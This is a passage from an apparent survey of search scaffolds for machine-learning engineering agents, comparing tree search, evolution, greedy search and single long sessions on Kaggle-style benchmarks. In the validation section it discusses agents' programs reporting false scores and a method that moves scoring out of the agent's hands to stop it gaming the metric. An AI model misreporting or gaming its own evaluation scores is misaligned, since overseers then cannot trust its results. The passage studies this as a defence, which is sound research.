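
In exchange, a revision starts from a program that has already beaten others. A simple model shows when this trade is worthwhile. In the model, draft quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, and each revision changes quality by a normally distributed amount with a mean of −1 point and a standard deviation of 1, so 16% of revisions help. A scaffold that keeps only the helpful ones gains an average of 0.083 points per revision. If the mean is −2, only 2% help and the gain falls to 0.0085 points. The table gives the expected lead of the final program over an average draft.

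| Attempts | All independent drafts | 4 drafts, then revisions that help 16% of the time | 4 drafts, then revisions that help 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.3 points | 4.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 6.7 points | 6.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 11.1 points | 3.9 points |

Each additional independent draft adds less, as each additional whole run did, while revisions keep adding at a steady rate. Linked attempts therefore do better in long runs, provided that the language model can improve a good program reasonably often. The calculation assumes that the scaffold measures quality without error and that there are always useful changes left to make. Neither assumption holds in practice, so the 11.1-point figure is optimistic. The calculation also leaves out a benefit of linking for weak language models, which often write programs that crash. A revision can fix such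 a program, while an independent attempt has to get everything right from the start.

The nodes of one tree are linked, so the group formula for pass@k applies only to whole runs. To get error bars for a search agent, a researcher therefore has to repeat the entire search.

To measure what the links between attempts contribute, Hambardzumyan and colleagues built a version of their scaffold without them. Eight agents work in parallel, and each starts over after every submission with no memory of its earlier work. In this version, k is the number of programs the eight agents finish in the time allowed. Brilliantov and colleagues also include a version in which every attempt begins from an empty tree.

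### What later scaffolds changed

Most later agents for these tasks build on AIDE, according to Ko and colleagues. Several change the source of the ideas they try. In *MLE-STAR*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) observed that language models favour familiar methods and may suggest logistic regression, a simple statistical model, for a text classification contest. Their scaffold first searches the web for strong models for the task, builds a program around each, and merges the programs as long as the validation score rises. It then alters or disables parts of the merged program to find which part affects the score most, and tries several rewrites of only that part before moving to another.

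*MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lets information cross between branches. When a branch stops improving, the scaffold shows the language model strong programs from other branches, and when the whole search stalls, it starts a new branch that combines ideas from several. The search also becomes greedier over time, because the exploration constant c falls and the scaffold increasingly skips UCT and draws from a short list of the best programs overall, weighted 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on by rank.

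Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, have the language model compare each new program with the best so far and write down a lesson about which change made the difference. Later prompts include these lessons, and 63% of those that the agent used came from a different branch. MARS also takes running time into account. Its reward for a program v is

R(v) = G(v) × (t(v) / L(v))^w

where G(v) is the rescaled score, t(v) the running time and L(v) the time limit. The exponent w has to be negative if slow programs are to lose reward. With w = −0.1, for example, a program that used a quarter of its limit would get a reward 15% higher than an equally accurate one that used all of it. Under a fixed time budget, that preference leaves room for more attempts.

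Other researchers have tried to waste fewer of those attempts. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) adds a debugging assistant that shares what was learned from one node's crash with the whole tree. Every node in AIDE requires one execution. Ko and colleagues train a model to predict an experiment's outcome, which gives the scaffold information about a program before it runs it.

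The newest scaffolds hand more of the search to the language model. In *ScienceFlow*, a saved state is a snapshot of the agent's entire workspace, including code, trained models, cached data and notes. The agent works freely until it replies without using a tool or its context is nearly full. It then looks at the saved states and their validation scores, chooses one to resume without a formula such as UCT, and decides whether to continue in the same direction or try another. *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) builds its scaffold, Iris, around a loop of investigating questions and revising the agent's knowledge, instead of a search over programs. *MLExpert* goes further and trains the language model to direct long experiments, using results that arrive many steps after the decisions that led to them.

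Attempts are harder to count in systems like ScienceFlow. An AIDE run with 50 nodes executed 50 programs, but a ScienceFlow agent can run many small experiments between two snapshots, and counting snapshots would miss them. For such an agent, GPU-hours used are a better measure of how much searching went into a score.

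## Does the search strategy matter, or do the model and its tools?

In Chan and colleagues' 2024 comparison, AIDE won medals at roughly twice the rate of the next best scaffold, and o1-preview at roughly twice the rate of GPT-4o. The experiment could not show which part of AIDE was responsible, because AIDE differed from the other scaffolds in its search rule, prompts, way of running code and persistence. Later experiments tried to vary one part at a time.

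### Operators, policies and the environment

Toledo and colleagues rebuilt AIDE in their own software environment, AIRA-dojo, and tested it on the 22 tasks of MLE-bench Lite. Each run had one H200 GPU for up to 24 hours. Most of the experiments used DeepSeek R1, an open model that they could host themselves, and they repeated the main comparison with OpenAI's o3. They chose the small task set so that they could run each task more times, because scores varied widely between runs.

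"AI Research Agents for Machine Learning" tested greedy, Monte Carlo tree and evolutionary search with two sets of operators, AIDE's and a new one. With AIDE's operators, the more complex search policies did not perform significantly better than greedy search, according to a later summary by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom worked on both projects. They caution that noisy validation scores confound this finding. The new operators improved greedy search, and the choice of policy could then improve results further. The best combination won medals in 47.7% of runs, up from 39.6% for the previous best agent.

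Toledo and colleagues concluded that AIDE's operators, not its search policy, had limited its performance. Their own operators show the language model less of the rest of the tree, but they also tell reasoning models to think at length before answering. The models wrote about twice as much text as a result, so some of the gain may come from more thinking per step.

The environment mattered at least as much. AIDE scored 10.68 points higher in AIRA-dojo than in the published results. When Toledo and colleagues reran their best agents in a newer version of AIRA-dojo, the medal rate rose seven points to 55%. The 10.68-point gain may not come from the software alone, because they also used a larger graphics card than the original benchmark and stopped any single program after four hours instead of nine. The shorter limit made no difference to the scores in preliminary tests, but it produced more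 working programs per run.

### Independent attempts on eight GPUs

Hambardzumyan and colleagues built AIRA2 partly to find out whether search helps once the operators and the validation scores are better. They ran it with Gemini 3.0 Pro on the 30 tasks of MLE-bench-30, three times per task, for 72 hours on eight H200 cards. They then removed one component at a time. The table gives the mean percentile rank at three points in the run, with standard errors of 3.2 to 3.9 points.

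| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight GPUs, independent attempts | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One GPU, with evolution | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Eight GPUs, single-call operators | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Full system with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

In the version where the eight agents work independently, all candidate programs are scored on the same hidden validation data and the system keeps the best one. This version improved quickly at first but gained only 1.2 points between 24 and 72 hours, while the full system gained 4.2. After 72 hours it was only 1.7 points ahead of a single GPU with evolution, despite using eight times as much compute. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that parallel workers must share results to reach a higher score, and that otherwise they only reach the same score sooner.

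The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. At 24 hours the gap is 7.8 points, with a standard error of about 5 points if the errors in the two scores, each with a standard error of 3.5, are independent. At 72 hours the gap is 10.8 points, a little over two standard errors. The standard errors appear to include the large differences in difficulty between tasks, which a task-by-task comparison would cancel, so the evidence for evolution is probably stronger than this rough calculation suggests.

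Changing the model had a similar effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.7 points higher than Gemini 3.0 Pro in the same scaffold at 24 hours. At three hours it scored 11.8 points higher, while evolution had added 5.2 points by then. The ablations all used Gemini 3.0 Pro, so it is unclear whether the newer model would gain as much from evolution.

The AIRA2 paper lists three main limitations. Public solutions to old Kaggle competitions may be in the models' training data, so more search may partly mean more chances to recall one. People had to prepare the hidden validation splits for each task. AIRA2 is also built for large amounts of compute, so it may be a poor choice for short runs or a single GPU.

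### Greedy search and the density of improvements

Published agents usually come with their own code editor and way of running experiments, either of which can raise the score. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents the same editor and the same program for running experiments, so they differed only in how they chose what to try next. All six used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In each of the 18 tasks, the agent starts from a published research codebase, in an area such as privacy, fairness or continual learning, and has to improve on its baseline result. Each agent attempted each task three times, for a total of 324 runs of 100 steps each, where a step is one execution of the validation command.

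Raw scores on these tasks have different scales, so Zou and colleagues converted them into

improvement = max(0, (agent − baseline) / |best possible − worst possible|)

An agent that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 0.1. The researchers also compared each agent with the others on each task and computed its win rate, the share of these comparisons in which its test score was strictly better. The table includes a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which they built after seeing the first results.

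| Agent | Search | Mean improvement | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then several branches | 0.208 | 58.6% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search with a journal | 0.193 | 56.2% |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 56.2% |
| AIDE | Tree search that improves the best node | 0.178 | 49.4% |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 | 52.8% |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains of revisions | 0.132 | 40.4% |
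| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 28.4% |

Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is the simplest of these. It keeps a change if the validation score rises and otherwise undoes it. Autoresearch almost tied with The AI Scientist v2, which has four research stages, a search tree and a journal that the language model maintains.

The lower half of the ranking is based on little evidence. Autoresearch leads OpenEvolve by 0.041 on average, but by only 0.012 without one privacy task, on which Autoresearch scored 0.575 and OpenEvolve 0.032. By win rate, which no single task can dominate, OpenEvolve ranks above AIDE and close to the leaders.

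To explain why greedy search did so well, Zou and colleagues distinguish tasks by how often a small change helps. Where small changes often help, the search can use most of its steps to collect improvements one after another, and trying other branches wastes steps. Where they rarely help, greedy search stalls. Suppose change A lowers accuracy by one point on its own, but A and B together raise it by three. Autoresearch undoes A immediately and never tries B on top of it, while a tree search keeps the version with A and may return to it.

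In one AIRA2 run, the task was to predict magnetic interactions between atoms in a molecule. Adding a training objective lowered the validation score, and a greedy rule would probably have dropped the change. The agent read the log, saw that training had used 15 minutes of the nine hours allowed, and trained a larger model for longer. The result was good enough for a bronze medal, and later revisions reached gold.

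Zou and colleagues sorted the 18 tasks by density after the experiment. Autoresearch came first on the dense tasks and sixth on the sparse ones. AdaptiveSearch works like Autoresearch until the validation score has not risen for a set number of steps, then opens several branches from the best programs so far. It had the highest mean and ranked in the top two on both groups of tasks. This is only weak support for the account, because the researchers designed AdaptiveSearch after seeing the results on the same tasks they tested it on. Its lead of 0.015 is also small compared with the variation between runs.

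Neither the number of distinct solutions an agent tried nor its token use correlated significantly with its final score. Zou and colleagues caution that they removed each agent's own editor and supporting systems, so their results may understate how well the complete agents work. They also caution that six agents do not cover every design and that a different step limit could change the ranking. The step limit matters for comparisons with AIRA2, whose lead over independent attempts grew as its runs got longer.

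### One long session in place of a search program

Brilliantov and colleagues, in a paper dated October 2026, tested how much scaffolding a strong model needs. They built their variants on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and ran each on one A100 GPU, using the open model GLM 5.2 by default.

They first tested the effect of tools. In the chat version, the language model receives a description of the task and data and has to reply with a complete program. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and writes a corrected version. In the coding-session version, the model can open files, run commands and test pieces of code before it starts one full training run. Both versions had six hours to produce a single submission. Access to the tools had by far the largest effect in the study, and even the fairly small Gemma 4 31B benefited.

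In AIRA2, the corresponding change had less effect. Replacing its agents with single calls to the language model lowered performance by 5.5 percentile points at three hours and 2.3 at 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues explain that the evolutionary loop passes error messages and program output from one call to the next, so given enough time it can do much of what an agent does in a session.

Brilliantov and colleagues then chained coding sessions together for 24 hours on 29 tasks, using four rules for what each new session starts from. "Chain" always continues from the latest program, and "greedy" from the one with the best validation score. "Best-of-N" starts from nothing every time. "UCB1" balances good scores against neglected programs, and picks the program n with the highest value of

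r(n) / (N − 1) + c·√(ln(N + 1) / (C(n) + 1))

where N is the number of programs in the tree and C(n) the number of direct revisions of n. The rank r(n) runs from 0 for the worst to N − 1 for the best, and uses the best score found among n and its descendants. The constant c is 0.75. In a tree of ten programs, the best one with three revisions gets a value of 1.58. A program with rank 4 and no revisions gets 1.61, so the search would go there next. Unlike the UCT rule that Toledo and colleagues used, this one compares all programs at once and doesn't average over a branch.

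| Strategy | Mean percentile | Single session's lead, percentile points | Single session's lead in medal rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 5.1 (1.3 to 9.0) | 11.9 (5.6 to 18.6) |
| Chain | 64.7 | 4.6 (1.0 to 8.4) | 7.7 (1.1 to 14.8) |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 3.1 (−0.4 to 6.7) | 6.6 (0.5 to 12.8) |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 2.4 (−1.1 to 5.9) | 6.6 (0.4 to 12.9) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. No difference between the four rules was statistically significant. The largest was UCB1's lead of 2.7 percentile points over best-of-N, with an interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

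The table also compares the four rules with Malena, a single coding session that fills the whole 24 hours. Whenever the model ends its turn early, it gets a short message saying how much time is left and telling it to continue. The model itself decides which program to revise. Malena reached a mean percentile of 69.3 and won medals in 59.4% of runs.

Part of this lead may come from Malena's three extra tools: one that lists its submissions, one that reports the remaining time and hardware status, and one that runs jobs in the background. When Brilliantov and colleagues removed the status and background tools, the percentile fell to 65.3 and the medal rate to 50.6%, about the level of the search rules. Removing only the background tool did no harm, so a long session seems to need a way to check the time. In the shorter sessions, the same two tools added only an insignificant 1.4 points. Automatic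 time reminders at fixed points in the run lowered Malena's score by 5.5 percentile points.

Using more agents did not help either. On a subset of 14 harder tasks, Malena's medal rate was 55.7%. It fell to 45.2% when Malena was encouraged to delegate work to subagents and to 52.4% when three independent copies ran on the same machine, but neither change was significant. When the three copies could send one another messages, the rate fell to 33.3%, a significant drop. The three copies shared one graphics card, so this does not test a team in which each agent has its own.

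### Comparison with published scaffolds

For the final test, Brilliantov and colleagues ran Malena and four published scaffolds with the same models, hardware and 24-hour limit. MLEvolve, the tree search described earlier, makes single calls to the language model. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and has agents test them. AiScientist, a different system from The AI Scientist, is one agent with a set of research tools and written logs. ScienceFlow runs parallel agents that save and resume states. The researchers first repaired four of the 30 tasks because their files lacked necessary data or revealed answers. Each cell in the table gives the medal rate, then the mean percentile.

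| Scaffold | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 60.0%, 72.8 | 62.5%, 69.7 | 44.4%, 58.5 | 17.8%, 32.4 |
| Arbor | 60.0%, 68.5 | 45.8%, 59.3 | 50.0%, 61.2 | not tested |
| AiScientist | 52.2%, 64.2 | 47.1%, 61.4 | 45.6%, 59.1 | 20.0%, 33.0 |
| MLEvolve | 50.0%, 63.9 | 39.2%, 54.3 | 26.7%, 42.5 | 22.2%, 42.9 |
| ScienceFlow | not tested | 24.4%, 47.6 | 34.4%, 50.0 | not tested |

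With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of runs and the best of the four published scaffolds in 47.1%. Malena's lead over all four was significant. With Kimi K3, it tied with Arbor on medals and led on percentile. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor scored somewhat higher, but the difference was within the noise. Three of the systems were also tested on 40 tasks from NatureBench, where an agent tries to beat the published result of a scientific paper. With GLM 5.2, Malena succeeded on 21.7% of tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, Malena succeeded on 26.7% and AiScientist on 27.1%.

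These results show that a strong model loses little without a search program. The scaffold still matters. With GLM 5.2, the medal rate ranged from 24.4% to 62.5% across scaffolds. Settings can also matter a lot. On ten tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, MLEvolve's medal rate was 0% with maximum-length reasoning and 25% with medium-length reasoning, because shorter reasoning let it finish 63 programs per run instead of 19. The researchers used the medium setting for that model and the maximum for all others. They attribute the problem to DeepSeek V4 Flash, but a scaffold that depends on many separate calls could also do somewhat worse when other models reason at maximum length.

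The study lists a possible difference in tuning effort between Malena and the other scaffolds as a limit, and it describes the bugs fixed and settings tried for those scaffolds. Its other limits are wide confidence intervals, a focus on single workers, and Kaggle tasks that the models may have seen in training. A check for copied code compared about 925,000 pairs of Malena programs and public solutions and flagged none. Malena costs more to run than some rivals because it sends the whole earlier conversation to the model again on every turn. With GLM 5.2, model calls came to about $12 per run, compared with $2 for AiScientist. The rented graphics card costs more than either, at $24 to $85 for 24 hours.

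The transcripts suggest that an outside search program added so little because the model was already doing its own search, mostly by improving one line of work. On a task to identify individual whales from photographs, Malena settled on a two-stage method within the first 17 of 80 recorded checkpoints. It used the rest to replace the image model, raise the resolution, adjust thresholds and combine models. It reused its data-loading code, trained models and validation split throughout.

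### Why the results on independent attempts differ

Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that shared results were essential, while Brilliantov and colleagues found no significant difference between linked and independent attempts. These findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because Malena's attempts are not independent. It remembers everything it has tried, except what is lost when a long conversation is summarized. In both studies, attempts that started from nothing did worse than a system that built on earlier work. Brilliantov and colleagues dispute only that a separate program has to manage that work.

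The four search rules tested by Brilliantov and colleagues are the closer comparison with AIRA2, but those runs stopped after only 24 GPU-hours. AIRA2 reached 24 GPU-hours after three hours on eight GPUs, when evolution led independent attempts by 5.2 points. That is within Brilliantov and colleagues' interval of −1.4 to 6.6 for UCB1's lead over best-of-N. In AIRA2, evolution's lead grew to 7.8 points after 192 GPU-hours and 10.8 after 576. This fits the simple model of drafts and revisions, in which linked attempts pull ahead only in long runs. Brilliantov and colleagues also saw best-of-N start well and then slow down.

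The two studies also count attempts differently. In AIRA2, an independent attempt ends when an agent submits a program, and eight agents can make many such attempts in a day. Brilliantov and colleagues allow each session up to six hours and one full training run, so a 24-hour sequence may contain only a handful of attempts. With so few programs in the tree to choose from, a search rule is unlikely to produce a visible advantage.

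Limited statistical power explains some of the rest. Brilliantov and colleagues compare the methods task by task, which removes differences in difficulty, but their intervals still include both zero and a lead of several points for UCB1. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not rule out a useful gain.

Compute and noise may not fully explain why the studies' results differ, because the studies also used different models and different ways of choosing the final program. Brilliantov and colleagues' independent attempts did as well as UCB1 on the best test score in each run (71.0 against 70.9), so the small deficit of the independent attempts came from picking the wrong program. AIRA2 scored every candidate on the same hidden data, which should make such mistakes less common, but independent attempts still fell behind. Testing evolution with Gemini 3.1 Pro, or the four search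 rules on several hundred GPU-hours, would help separate these causes.

### Weaker models and scaffolds

Gemma 4 31B, the smallest model in Brilliantov and colleagues' comparison, scored 10.5 percentile points higher with the search program MLEvolve than with Malena (interval 6.4 to 14.7), although the difference in medals was not significant. MLEvolve prompts the model for one specific step at a time, such as a draft or a repair, and keeps track of the rest. With Malena, the model has to plan a whole day of work itself. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training on coding tasks now gives strong models the skills that scaffolds used to supply. Gemma also has a smaller context window, so it may lose important details when the conversation is summarised. Capping GLM 5.2 at 64,000 tokens of context lowered Malena's medal rate from 57.5% to 50.0% on ten tasks, but the intervals overlap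 widely.

*MLExpert* reports results for other models on MLE-bench Lite, both in its own specialised scaffold and in Claude Code or Codex, the general coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. In both kinds of scaffold the model chooses the next experiment, so the comparison does not test tree search. The specialised scaffold raised the score of one small model from 36.4% to 47.0% but lowered the scores of two others, from 42.4% to 37.9% and from 47.0% to 39.4%. Kimi K3 scored 72.7% either way, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.3% in the specialised scaffold and 72.7% in Codex, a difference of one task out of 22. A specialised scaffold therefore does not always help a small model, and Gemma's gain may depend on how closely MLEvolve directs each step.

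Training the model made a far larger difference. MLExpert trained Qwen3.6-35B on demonstrations of machine learning engineering and on the results of the model's own experiments. In MLExpert's scaffold, this raised the share of tasks on which the model earned medals from 37.9% to 72.7%. Moving the trained model to Claude Code lowered that share by only three points, to 69.7%.

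## How well does a validation score pick the best candidate?

Any search depends on validation scores, because an agent cannot measure anything else while it works. Toledo and colleagues checked how well these scores predicted the hidden test scores during AIDE's 24-hour runs, with 20 runs for each of the 22 tasks in MLE-bench Lite. For every point in time, they computed the medal rate AIDE would earn if its validation scores were test scores, and the rate it would actually earn. The validation-based rate rose throughout the 24 hours, while the actual rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

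Toledo and colleagues extended their experiments to 90 hours, with ten runs per task. With their own operators, greedy search and Monte Carlo tree search both improved for about 50 hours. Tree search then got worse, while greedy search reached a medal rate of about 53%, six percentage points above the best 24-hour result, before it also declined. Validation scores kept rising throughout, so they concluded that the agents were overfitting.

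### How a score can rise while quality does not

Suppose a search has reached a true accuracy of 80%, and every program it tries afterwards has the same true accuracy. Each validation score has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best validation score will average 81.5% after 10 programs, 82.5% after 100 and 83.2% after 1,000. The scaffold will have recorded a series of improvements, but the program it would submit will still have a true accuracy of 80%.

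This kind of luck explains why test scores stall, but not why they fall. If all validation scores are equally noisy, the noise formula for best-of-k implies that the chosen program's true quality does not drop, on average, as the number of candidates grows. For test scores to fall, some validation scores have to be much less reliable than others. Suppose one program in a hundred has a bug that gives it a perfect validation score, but its true quality is only average. A scaffold that submits the highest-scoring program will submit a buggy one about 10% of the time after 10 programs, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Once the best bug-free program stops improving quickly, more searching makes the submission worse on average.

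Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a bug of this type. In one Kaggle competition, entrants predict whether people will prefer one chatbot's answer, the other's, or neither, and are scored by log loss, where 0 is perfect. An agent's program stored the correct outcomes as text but gave the scoring function a list of numbers as the possible outcomes. The function found no matches, so it returned 0.0 whatever the predictions were. A scaffold that relies on the score a program reports for itself would keep this program as the best until time ran out.

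Smaller errors occur when a program happens to draw an easy split of the data, or when the language model that extracts the scores misreads or misses one.

### Replacing validation scores with test scores

To measure the cost of these errors, Toledo and colleagues gave the scaffold test scores that no real user would have. They compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Score that guides the search | Score that picks the final program |
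|---|---|---|
| Val/Val (normal practice) | Validation | Validation |
| Val/Test | Validation | Test |
| Test/Test | Test | Test |

Using test scores instead of validation scores both to guide the search and to make the final choice raised the medal rate by 9.4 percentage points for tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, 15 for greedy search with the new operators and 16.6 for AIDE. Using test scores only for the final choice raised it by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent.

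For tree search and evolution, a better final choice accounted for the whole gain. The validation scores were good enough to lead these searches to strong programs, but not to identify the strongest one at the end. For the two greedy agents, a better final choice recovered more than 60% of the gain. The rest came from better guidance during the search, which makes sense because a greedy search puts all its effort into whichever program scores highest, so a lucky score can misdirect the later search as well as the final choice.

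These gains are upper limits, because oracle selection also rewards luck on the test examples.

Toledo and colleagues then asked how much an agent would gain if it could submit several programs. They took the top k programs by validation score and counted the best test score among them. With three submissions, performance rose by a further 10%. If that figure means points of medal rate, as their other percentages do, three submissions recover most of what perfect selection would add. The top three by validation score also did better than three random programs, so validation scores are useful for making a shortlist, even though they are poor at ranking the programs on it.

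The three-submission result, like pass@8, relies on the test score to decide which attempt counts, so it does not help someone who has to deploy one program.

### Hidden Consistent Evaluation

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried to make the validation score itself more reliable. Their method, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, takes scoring away from the agent. Before the search starts, it randomly divides the labelled data into three parts:

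- 80% for training, which the agent can use freely.
- 10% for search. The scaffold scores every program on these examples and tells the agent the score, but the agent never gets the labels.
- 10% for selection. The scaffold uses these only after the search ends, to choose the program to submit.

The data split stays the same for every program and every repeated run. Agents hand in their programs, and the scaffold runs and scores them in a separate container. An agent therefore cannot report a wrong score, whether through a bug, an easy split or an attempt to game the metric. However, AIRA2's chosen program has less training data because AIRA2 submits it without retraining it on the other 20%, while the published agents in the comparison could train on everything.

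The researchers tested the method by running AIRA2 both with it and with the older arrangement, in which agents choose their own splits and report their own scores. The table gives the mean percentile rank on MLE-bench-30.

| Version, eight GPUs | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| With self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
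| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The text of the paper gives smaller gains, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, because each gain has a standard error of about 5.5 points if the errors in the two versions are independent. The difference between the two sets of figures is well within that error, and both sets are more than two standard errors above zero.

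Hidden Consistent Evaluation has a larger effect than most changes to the search. Removing evolution lowered AIRA2's score by 7.8 points at 24 hours, and removing Hidden Consistent Evaluation lowered it by about twice as much. One GPU with hidden scoring reached 56.8 at 24 hours, the same as eight GPUs with self-reported scores, and after 72 hours it was ahead by 63.5 to 56.3. A group with a fixed budget could therefore gain more from a better way of scoring programs than from eight times the hardware.

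Hidden scoring did not remove the selection gap entirely. If AIRA2 had picked its final program by test score, it would have gained about 4 more percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72 hours.

### Noise or overfitting?

A search can overfit its validation data by learning the particular examples. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that this did not cause the decline seen in earlier agents. If AIRA2 had been overfitting the search examples, choosing the final program by its search score should have given worse test results as the run went on, but the results kept improving. Choosing by selection examples that the search had not used did only marginally better than choosing by the search examples, even though the scaffold had used thousands of GPU-minutes to optimise against the search examples. They attribute the earlier decline to inconsistent evaluation, meaning lucky splits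 and false successes, and add that true overfitting could still appear when agents get more compute.

Their experiment supports part of this, since it shows that a search can use a fixed, hidden set of examples for 72 hours on eight GPUs without overfitting to it. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong in earlier systems, because Hidden Consistent Evaluation fixes the split, moves the scoring code outside the agent's control and hides the labels, all at the same time. With visible labels, a program can set its decision threshold, stopping point or ensemble weights on the same examples that it then uses to score itself. Hiding the labels would also prevent this form of overfitting. Comparing the two versions of AIRA2 therefore cannot show how much of the 15 points came from this overfitting and how much from random splits and bugs.

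The table also shows less of a decline than the paper's text suggests. With self-reported scores, the percentile rank fell from 56.8 to 56.3 between 24 and 72 hours, a change far smaller than the standard errors, while the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%. Most of the difference between the versions was already present after three hours. Self-reported scores seem to have hurt AIRA2 from the start, so gradual overfitting to the validation data cannot be the main problem.

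### Can the winning recipe fit in a short message?

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) argue in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that if a model scores well because it follows a good general recipe, an expert should be able to reproduce the score from a brief description of, for example, the type of network, the optimiser and the learning rate. A brief description will not be enough if the high score comes from quirks in the validation examples.

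Language model agents make this easy to test, because a new agent has no information about an earlier run except what is in its prompt. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Opus in three roles. An explorer trained models on one of eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds and received a validation score for each model. Whenever it set a new best score, a compressor read the record of its work and wrote a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often less than a word). A reproducer then trained its own model using the prompt and the training data, without access to the validation data or the explorer's code.

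They also proved a limit on how misleading a validation score can be under such conditions. Suppose the message to the reproducer must be one of M possible messages, and the validation set has n examples. With a probability of at least 95%, the reproducer's validation accuracy differs from its true accuracy by no more than

√(ln(2M / 0.05) / (2n))

This is because each message leads to one model, so validation can only select among M models, however long the explorer searched. M is the number of messages the compressor could have written, and it appears inside a logarithm, so doubling the message length raises the limit by only about 40%.

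For 32-token messages, the guarantee is still loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit is about 20 points for 5,000 validation examples and 6 points for 50,000. Bertran and colleagues explain that the guarantee is loose because it gives every possible string of tokens equal weight, although almost none of them are sensible recipes. It also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

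A second experiment gave tighter guarantees by telling the explorer only whether each model beat the best so far, not its score. The run ended after 50 models or seven improvements. There are about 14 million ways to reach a seventh improvement, which gives a limit of 4.7 points on the validation score's error with 5,000 examples. A sharper calculation for accuracy reduces this to 2.5 points or less in every case tested. On the five classification datasets, the validation scores differed from the scores on separate holdout data by 0.0 to 1.9 points. On the holdout data of all eight datasets, explorers given only this feedback matched or slightly beat those given full scores, so the agents gained little from the exact scores.

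In the compression experiment, the explorers' validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight datasets. Reproducers with 32 tokens matched the explorer in 38 of 41 cases, failing twice on ImageNet and once on CIFAR-10, both image classification datasets. Reproducers with an empty prompt only reached about the level of the explorer's first attempt.

The test for a match is generous, however. A reproducer passes if the explorer's score is no more than 5% better in relative terms. On SST-2, where models judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, reproducers with an empty prompt reached 91.1% accuracy, and the one-bit search finished at 94.3%. That is a 3.5% relative difference, so a reproducer with no information could have passed. The test is more informative on a synthetic gene-expression dataset, where the corresponding figures were 61.8% and 74.9%.

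Bertran and colleagues then deliberately induced overfitting. They gave explorers the validation examples with their labels and told them that their only objective was to maximise validation accuracy. For some datasets they also shrank the validation set (to 200 images for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at each of those 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. A scaffold could treat a failed reproduction as a warning of overfitting, but this would require an extra training run for each program checked.

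Studies of human researchers had already suggested that ordinary reuse of a benchmark does little harm. Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models' accuracy fell on the new examples, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), however, found that overfitting was common in automatic tuning of model settings. It was usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the tuned settings did worse than the defaults.

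The agents in the main experiments of Bertran and colleagues worked under conditions very like Hidden Consistent Evaluation, with fixed splits, hidden examples and outside scoring. Their validation sets were also large. With 5,000 examples and an accuracy of 94%, the standard error of a score is only a third of a percentage point. The results therefore agree with AIRA2's where the two studies overlap. An AIDE run on a small Kaggle dataset differs because the agent has visible labels, few examples and no instruction to cheat. Neither study isolates what goes wrong in that setting.

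### One long session and many separate ones

Brilliantov and colleagues measured the selection gap for the five strategies in their 24-hour comparison on 29 tasks. Figures are in percentile points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Strategy | Self-selection | Oracle selection | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena (one long session) | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.2) |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 (1.4 to 2.9) |
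| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 (2.5 to 5.4) |
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 (4.3 to 9.6) |

Malena's best programs were hardly better than best-of-N's, so its 5.1-point lead in the submitted results came almost entirely from choosing better among its own programs.

A small gap doesn't always mean good results. Chain has the second smallest gap, but its best program was worse than those of the other four. When every program is a slight revision of the last, picking the wrong one makes little difference.

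Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that Malena chooses well because it reuses one validation split, which makes its scores comparable. Independent sessions each design their own split, so the scaffold has to rank scores that are on different scales. If this is right, the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods, not with the number of programs. They did not test this prediction and present it only as a hypothesis.

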